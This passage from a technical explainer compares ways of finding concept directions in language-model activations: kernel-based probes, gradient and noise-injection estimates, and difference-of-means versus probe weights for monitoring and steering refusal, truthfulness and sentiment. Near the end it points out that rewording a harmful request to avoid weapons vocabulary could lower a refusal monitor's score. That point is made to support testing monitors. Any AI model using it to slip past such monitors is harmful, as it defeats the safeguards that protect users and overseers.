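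They also prove that the estimate converges to the right subspace as n grows, and compare it with older methods in simulations. For the link t⁴, with ten Gaussian inputs and 100 examples, the average error corresponds to 5.5 degrees for the network, 6.5 for MAVE, 26 for principal Hessian directions and 39 for sliced inverse regression. With 30 inputs and 200 examples, MAVE did better than the network.

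The network's advantage was largest when the link function had a jump and depended on three index directions. With six inputs and 1,000 examples, the network's estimate was 0.075 from the true subspace, compared with 0.92 for MAVE and 1.65 for sliced inverse regression. A random subspace would be about 1.73 away.

None of these simulations had more than 30 inputs. The theorems also describe the best-fitting network, which training may not find, and the earlier limits on practical algorithms still apply.

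### The Recursive Feature Machine

The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) estimates gradients with a kernel method and uses them to improve the kernel. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, trace it to work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues on which input directions neural networks emphasise. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses it as a nonlinear probe on language-model activations. It works as follows:

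1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of activations with the kernel K(h, h′) = exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / L), where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Fit a kernel ridge regression. The predictor is f̂(h) = α₁K(h₁, h) + … + αₙK(hₙ, h), with coefficients α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities and λ is the ridge penalty.
4. Compute the gradient of f̂ at each training activation, and replace M with the average gradient outer product: the average of each gradient times its own transpose.
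5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then take the leading eigenvectors of M.

After the first round, differences along directions that barely affect the predictor add little to the distance. Two activations are then close if they have similar projections on the directions that matter, even if they are far apart in the full space. If M captures the right subspace, the problem of empty neighbourhoods mostly disappears.

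RFM is weakest in its first round. For whitened Gaussian activations with d = 4096, squared distances between pairs vary by only about 2%, so the first predictor is close to an ordinary ridge regression. If the link is even, this predictor may contain little signal, and later rounds can only reweight the signal it contains. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the first kernel can fit a curve more easily. Every gradient of f̂ is a combination of differences between training activations, multiplied by M. With fewer examples than dimensions, RFM therefore can't recover any part of β outside the span of the sample.

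Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate gradients. Suppose a predictor is exactly right except for a ripple, 0.01·sin(1000·bᵀh), along an irrelevant direction b of length 1. No prediction is off by more than 0.01, but the ripple adds about 50 to the average squared slope along b, which is usually enough to make b the leading eigenvector. The ridge penalty and a wide kernel suppress such ripples, so tuning them affects the estimated direction as well as the predictions.

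Cheng and colleagues analyse a simpler version with a linear predictor and several labels per example. With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the first round finds the subspace exactly, and later rounds only change the weight on each direction. With n examples, the error in M is of order √(d/n) and doesn't build up over the rounds. At d = 4096 and n = 1,000, √(d/n) is about 2, so the bound is little help for a typical activation dataset.

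The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) and *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) both choose the sign that makes the projection correlate positively with the labels. For an even link, the population correlation is zero, so the chosen sign depends only on sampling noise.

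### How nonlinear are the links in practice?

Existing comparisons don't show that RFM consistently detects concepts better than a linear probe. On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, RFM scores 91.6% at the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 92.0% for linear regression and 92.8% for logistic regression. If links in language models were strongly non-monotone, RFM should do much better than the linear probes.

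The table shows results for the same model on three other datasets. The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of true cases that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
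| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

Across these datasets and three models (this one, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B), RFM scored highest in four of nine cases, tied for first in one and trailed in four. Its largest lead was on AgentHarm with Llama-3.3-70B, where it scored 0.850, compared with 0.731 for logistic regression and 0.669 for linear regression.

Even that lead is hard to attribute to a nonlinear link. On AgentHarm with the smaller model, the two linear methods differ by 0.22, about seven times the gap between RFM and linear regression. Regularisation and the choice of cutoff can evidently matter more than whether the predictor is linear.

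Small gaps also don't imply that the links are close to linear. If the label depends on a single projection through a rising link, a linear probe with the right direction ranks examples as well as any nonlinear predictor can. The two would tie whether the link were a steep threshold, a gentle slope or a curve that levels off at one third. A tie is evidence against a feature like the country property in the earlier puzzle, which only a nonlinear probe could detect.

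The evidence is weaker for features that take more data to detect than the datasets contain, because RFM would miss them too. The labels also describe a text's content, which may have a simpler link than the model's later behavior.

### Gradients from the model itself

All of these methods infer gradients from pairs of activations and labels. For a language model, the researcher can also change h and run the remaining layers.

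If the behaviour is a differentiable output, such as the score of the token "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" as the first word of the answer, backpropagation gives its exact gradient with respect to h in one forward and one backward pass per prompt. If the output depends on h only through r directions, r prompts with linearly independent gradients are enough to determine the subspace, whereas least squares would need tens of thousands of labelled prompts at d = 4096. The eigenvalues of the average gradient outer product also show how close the dependence is to being low-dimensional.

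These backpropagated gradients measure how the output changes when h changes and the activations at the other tokens stay the same, whereas a probe estimates how the average label differs between prompts with different activations. Suppose the last token carries a copy of a harmfulness feature, but later layers read that feature only from earlier tokens. The copy's direction belongs to the central mean subspace because the copy predicts refusal, but the gradient along it is zero. An output can also be sensitive to a direction along which real activations never vary. A non-Gaussian distribution is therefore only one possible reason for a gradient and a least-squares direction to differ, as they do in Oskin's comparison.

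A judged refusal isn't directly differentiable, because the model samples discrete tokens and a judge then reads them. But at a nonzero temperature, h changes the probability of each possible answer smoothly, so the gradient of the expected verdict exists:

∇E[y | h] = E[y ∇ log P(answer | h)]

The researcher samples an answer, has it judged, and backpropagates through its log probability. Long answers make the estimate noisy because every token adds a term to the gradient.

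### Adding Gaussian noise to the activation

A method that needs no backpropagation is to add noise to h and see how the label changes. Let e be a standard normal vector with d coordinates. Applying Stein's lemma to f(h + σe), as a function of e with h fixed, gives

E[f(h + σe) e] = σ E[∇f(h + σe)]

The researcher draws noise e, runs the model on h + σe, records the label, and averages the product of label and noise over many draws. Dividing this average by σ estimates the average gradient in a cloud around h. This is the smoothed gradient of Yuan and colleagues, but the examples come from the cloud itself, so the method needs no weights or densities. Stein's lemma applies whatever the distribution of the activations, because e is Gaussian by construction. Smoothing also makes the method work for hard thresholds and yes/no verdicts.

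The earlier error formula gives the number of runs needed. Suppose β is scaled to length 1 and the model refuses when the projection of h on β exceeds a threshold. The earlier table then applies, with distance to the threshold measured in units of σ. For a relative squared error of 0.1 at d = 4096, a prompt exactly at the threshold takes about 64,000 runs, and one 3σ away takes 2.8 million.

Noise injection removes the distributional assumption but takes a lot of compute, because each run requires a generated answer and a verdict. Restricting the noise to 16 candidate directions reduces the number of runs from 64,000 to about 250, but the estimate then contains only the part of the gradient in the span of those directions.

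Choosing the inputs helps with difficult links. For the link t²exp(−t²) at d = 4096, methods that rely on randomly drawn Gaussian inputs need on the order of 17 million examples. But the link's slope is nonzero at most individual prompts, so with noiseless labels and small σ, roughly d runs around one such prompt are enough.

When slopes differ in sign across prompts, the researcher can combine the prompts by averaging outer products of the estimated gradients. Taking the outer product of an estimate with itself would add the variance of its error to M. Using two estimates from independent noise draws on the same prompt avoids this, because their errors are uncorrelated.

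### Choosing the noise level

A small σ keeps the model close to its normal operation but barely changes the label. If f is smooth and most of the variation in the label comes from sampling and judging, halving σ quadruples the number of runs needed. A large σ gives a stronger signal but averages the gradient over activations that the model would never produce.

This trade-off is severe in high dimensions because nearly all of the noise is in irrelevant directions. The noise typically has length σ√d, which is 64σ at d = 4096, but its component along β is typically only σ.

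In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how models respond to such disturbances. They rotated residual-stream activations towards a chosen direction at an early layer, without changing their length, and recorded how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, small rotations had little effect, and the response rose only after a larger one. This flat region is called an activation plateau.

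The plateau's width depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built candidate feature directions from differences of means between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Models were more sensitive to these directions than to mixtures of two of them. They found almost no such difference when they mixed random directions or the directions of greatest variance. The effect for a single pair is modest. In Gemma-2-9B, their fitted curve for wealth and gender implies that activations must move about 6% further along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions than along either one alone to leave the plateau. They found much larger differences between individual directions, up to about 70-fold when they measured the change in the model's output probabilities.

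Plateaus affect both ways of getting gradients. Backpropagation at h measures the slope on the plateau, which may be small and may point in a different direction from the changes that matter beyond the edge. Noise can reach beyond the edge, but isotropic noise does so inefficiently. Suppose leaving the plateau takes a 10-degree rotation towards β, which displaces the activation by about 17% of its length. Setting σ to this displacement would make the total noise about 11 times as long as the activation. With the same σ, noise in only 16 directions would be about 0.7 times as long as the activation.

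The study doesn't directly show which σ is best for a behaviour such as refusal. It measured the distance between activations, which can grow while the verdict stays the same, and it mostly perturbed the second layer. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement, so they may be narrower for perturbations at the middle layers, where researchers often look for concept directions.

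A researcher can repeat the estimate at several noise levels and look for a range over which the direction is stable. If the output is differentiable, they can also check whether they have used enough runs by averaging backpropagated gradients over the same noisy activations. This average gives the right side of Stein's identity directly, and the noise-injection estimate should agree with it at every σ.

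## Whether a direction that predicts behaviour also changes it

The copied harmfulness feature in the previous section predicted refusal without affecting it, so a direction that works well as a probe may work badly for steering.

### Filters, patterns and gradients

Three directions are easy to confuse:

- The index direction β contains the weights that best predict the label.
- The pattern Σβ is the direction in which the average activation moves as βᵀh rises. For a 0/1 label, it is parallel to the difference of means when the linearity condition holds.
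- The intervention gradient is the direction in which a small push on h changes the behaviour fastest.

In a 2014 neuroimaging paper, Haufe and colleagues distinguished patterns from prediction weights, which they called filters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to neural network activations.

For example, suppose h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s measures how harmful a text is, n is unrelated variation, and the two are independent with variance 1. Harmfulness equals h₁ − h₂, so the perfect probe has weights (1, −1), using h₂ only to cancel the n in h₁. But only h₁ moves when harmfulness changes, so the pattern is (1, 0).

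A push along the pattern has 1.4 times the effect of an equally long push along the probe's weights if later layers read only h₁, but the probe's weights are the better steering direction if later layers compute h₁ − h₂.

A general argument for using the difference of means is that adding it to an activation h shifts every linear function of h by that function's average difference between examples with and without the concept. Later layers therefore receive roughly the shift that normally accompanies the concept, whichever linear functions of h they use. Adding a probe's weights does not guarantee this.

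### A bystander that predicts refusal

The difference of means can also be the worse choice. Suppose the model refuses when h₁ + u is positive, where h₁ is a harmfulness signal in the last-token activation and u is another that later layers read from earlier tokens. A second coordinate of the activation, h₂, measures how much of the request is about weapons. Later layers don't use h₂, but it tends to be high when u is high.

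Suppose h₁, h₂ and u are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between h₁ and h₂ is 0.6, and the mean of u given the activation h = (h₁, h₂) is 0.5h₂. Given h, the sum h₁ + u has mean h₁ + 0.5h₂ and a fixed variance. The chance of refusal depends on h only through that mean, so the index direction is (1, 0.5).

This is the exact central subspace, so every consistent estimator will include h₂, no matter how much data it has. But changing h₂ inside the model doesn't affect refusal. The direction includes h₂ because h is missing u, which is part of the cause of refusal. If h also contained u, the index direction would put equal weight on h₁ and u and none on h₂.

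| Direction | Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Share of the variance of h₁ + u predicted | Effect of a small push of fixed length, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index direction | (1, 0.5) | 71% | 0.89 |
| Pattern | (1.3, 1.1) | 70% | 0.76 |
| Intervention gradient | (1, 0) | 65% | 1 |

In this example, the pattern steers worst because it includes the bystander's correlations with both h₁ and u. Activations and labels alone can't show which of the two examples a real model resembles, so finding out requires experiments on the model.

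### Probing and steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker ran such experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested directions from the ridge family as probes and as steering vectors. These directions approach the difference of means as λ grows. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

Their two main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness labels came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the sentiment labels came from 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured truthfulness steering by how much it raised the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one, and sentiment steering by how much it raised the log-odds of positive words relative to negative words as the next word of a review.

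Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared directions at the same level of side effect. They measured this level as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated sentences.

Probing worked best near λ = τ. The best probes ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the difference of means.

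The table shows steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference of means. In the original setup, the probe's input differed from the steered prompts. For example, the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steered prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. A second experiment matched the texts. For the last two columns, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one set of held-out examples and measured its effect on another.

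| Concept | Model | Direction at λ = τ, original texts | Direction at λ = τ, matched texts | Best steering direction, original texts | Best steering direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
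| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means. Matching the texts removed nearly all of this gain in Llama and Gemma and reduced it to 31% in Qwen. The ratios for truthfulness in Gemma are large because matching the texts removed an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the effect of the difference of means by two thirds.

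The separation between the best probe and the best steering direction was more stable, and held in all six rows with matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker also tested ten layers per model with the original texts. The best steering direction was nearer the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early Llama layer, where the difference of means barely steered. In 55 combinations, the range of near-best steering directions didn't overlap with the range of near-best probes.

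They could predict most of this pattern by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means. The directions near λ = τ had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and pushes along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong at the fixed side effect. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. Within this family, the intervention gradient seems to lie close to the difference of means, although the prediction was too low for Gemma and for intermediate sentiment directions.

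### Labels for texts and labels for behaviour

This study doesn't test the exact index direction of a behaviour. It had fewer examples than dimensions, so its best probes were heavily regularised, and its truthfulness and sentiment labels describe texts, not the model's behaviour. As the noise example shows, the weights that best decode a text's properties need not match what later layers use.

A third concept came closer to a behaviour label. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 trivia questions, collected six answers to each, and labelled each question by whether any of its answers was correct. When none was correct, the model had usually responded that it didn't know. They then steered towards "unknown" and looked at uncertain errors, wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when it answered again.

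Steering along the difference of means raised the share of these errors that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. The probe direction therefore steered much better here than it did for truthfulness. This may be because the labels were based on the model's own answers, but the chosen probes also had larger values of λ (between 3τ and 32τ in at least one half of the data), which brought them closer to the difference of means.

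### Weighing prediction against variance

Fel and colleagues compare probes and differences of means through continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. It chooses the unit vector v that maximises

R²(v) · V(v)^γ

R² is the squared correlation between the label and the projection on v, V is the variance of that projection, and γ sets how much weight V gets. At γ = 0, v is the least-squares or Fisher direction. At γ = 1, the product R²V is proportional to (vᵀΔ)², so the best v is the difference of means, Δ. As γ grows, v approaches the direction of greatest variance.

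Between 0 and 1, this is the ridge family again. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero, with v held to length 1, gives

v ∝ (Σ + [γV/(1 − γ)] I)⁻¹ Δ

Above 1, continuum regression continues past the difference of means to directions that Sadeghi and Becker's family doesn't contain.

Fel and colleagues tested these directions on a version of Waterbirds, an image dataset of landbirds and waterbirds. In their training images, every landbird had a land background and every waterbird a water background, so a classifier could label the birds correctly from the background alone. They estimated a background direction in the features of a frozen vision model, then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on that direction. They scored each classifier by its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

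At γ = 0, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with the difference of means.

The noise example shows why a penalty along the probe's weights can fail. A classifier with weights (1, 1) is orthogonal to the probe's weights, (1, −1), so the penalty has no effect on it, but its output rises with s because its weights aren't orthogonal to the pattern, (1, 0).

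This experiment changed how a classifier was trained rather than steering a language model. It also favoured the pattern, because Fel and colleagues estimated the directions from images of each bird on both backgrounds. That removed bystanders that differ between birds. An ordinary set of harmful and harmless prompts would not remove the equivalent bystanders.

### Comparisons of steering vectors

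*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* compares directions found by difference of means, logistic regression and RFM, the kernel method from the previous section. It covers 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and refusal, on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One version of the steering adds the same multiple of the direction to every activation, and another learns a multiple that depends linearly on the activation. The table shows success rates averaged over the four models.

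| Direction | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| Logistic regression | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| RFM | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Random Gaussian | 28.8% | 61.9% |

At a fixed strength, the three extraction methods are nearly equal, and none is best on all four models. When the strength is learned, RFM is best or tied for best on every model. But learning the strength improves each method by at least 8 points, which is more than any difference between the methods. Even random directions with a learned strength score close to extracted directions with a fixed one.

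Logistic regression does as well as the difference of means here, which seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's result. But the steering strengths in this comparison were fixed at values chosen for success on the task, and side effects weren't held equal. A direction could therefore score just as well even if it needed a more disruptive intervention to succeed.

The study also tested directions that two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, learned from examples of the desired output. These methods beat fixed-strength steering in most comparisons, but their directions detected concepts poorly, with an accuracy of 68–74% averaged over layers, compared with 66–68% for random Gaussian directions and 93–97% for RFM. A direction can therefore change a behaviour without predicting the related concept well.

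The choice of token can affect steering more than the choice of estimator. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* used RFM to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, such as moods and personas. The success rate ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which of four template tokens at the end of the prompt supplied the activations. Choosing the token separately at each layer, by how strongly it attended to the instruction that introduced the concept, raised the rate to 78%.

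### Dual steering

Adding a probe's weights β to an activation h also has a geometric problem. Doubling every coordinate of h doubles the difference of means but halves β, so the sum h + β has no meaning independent of the units. The weights belong to the dual space, the space of linear functions of h.

Sadeghi and Becker therefore used different rules to transfer probes and differences of means between models. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text, then transferred differences of means through the forward map and probes through the transpose of the reverse map. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. Transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the target's own steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons this share was smaller than the probes'. The comparisons cover three models and use two measures on different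 scales, so they only suggest a tendency.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose a way to steer with a probe at the final layer. There, the probability of each token is proportional to exp(hᵀu), where u is a learned vector for that token. Let C be the covariance of these vectors under the model's predicted probabilities. A small change δ in the activation changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about

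½ δᵀCδ

The smallest such change that raises the probe's score βᵀh by a given amount is proportional to C⁻¹β. Dual steering takes many of these steps and recomputes C after each one. Each step moves the average token vector along β, which is why the method adds the probe in the dual space. C is often close to singular, so Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C before inverting it.

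They prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, the one whose predictions differ least from the original's lies on this path, if such an activation exists. This activation also changes unrelated outputs as little as possible under further conditions, including that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every activation.

One test on Gemma-3-4B steered a sentence towards third-person verbs. Adding the probe vector directly raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to" during steering, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering generally preserved unrelated outputs better, but adding a plain difference of means often preserved them well too, apart from changes in their ranking.

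Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work, and bystanders would be a problem there. In the refusal example, changing h₂ raises the probe's score without affecting the output. A method that raises the score with the least disruption would therefore change only h₂, and refusal would stay the same. Replacing β with the intervention gradient would avoid this, but the researcher would first have to estimate that gradient by intervening on the model.

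### When prediction is enough

A researcher building a monitor may not need to know what causes the behaviour, because the monitor only has to predict it. A direction with no causal effect can still improve the prediction. In the refusal example, h₂ has no causal effect, but including it raises the share of variance predicted from 65% to 71%.

This works only while the correlations hold. Suppose the monitor is used on history questions about weapons, for which u is unrelated to both h₁ and h₂ but everything else stays the same. The index direction then predicts 46% of the variance of h₁ + u, less than the 50% that h₁ alone predicts. A user could also lower the monitor's score by rewording a harmful request to avoid weapons vocabulary. A monitor therefore needs testing on prompts that break the likely correlations, as well as on held-out prompts from the original mix.

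The best estimator depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Suitable estimator | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on similar prompts | Ridge-regularised Fisher probe or logistic regression; RFM or second-moment methods if linear probes fail | Accuracy on new prompts, including prompts that break likely correlations |
| Steer behaviour | Difference of means from matched prompts, or a ridge direction with a larger λ than the best probe | Change in behaviour at a fixed side effect, compared with a random direction |
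| Stop a classifier from relying on a concept | Difference of means from examples that differ only in that concept | Accuracy when the concept no longer matches the label |
| Find what later layers read | Backpropagated gradients or noise injection | Change in behaviour after a push at the same layer and token |

Sliced inverse regression and score-based estimators also look for directions that predict the label, whether or not those directions affect behaviour. More accurate estimates would therefore not remove the feature in the refusal example that predicts refusal without causing it.
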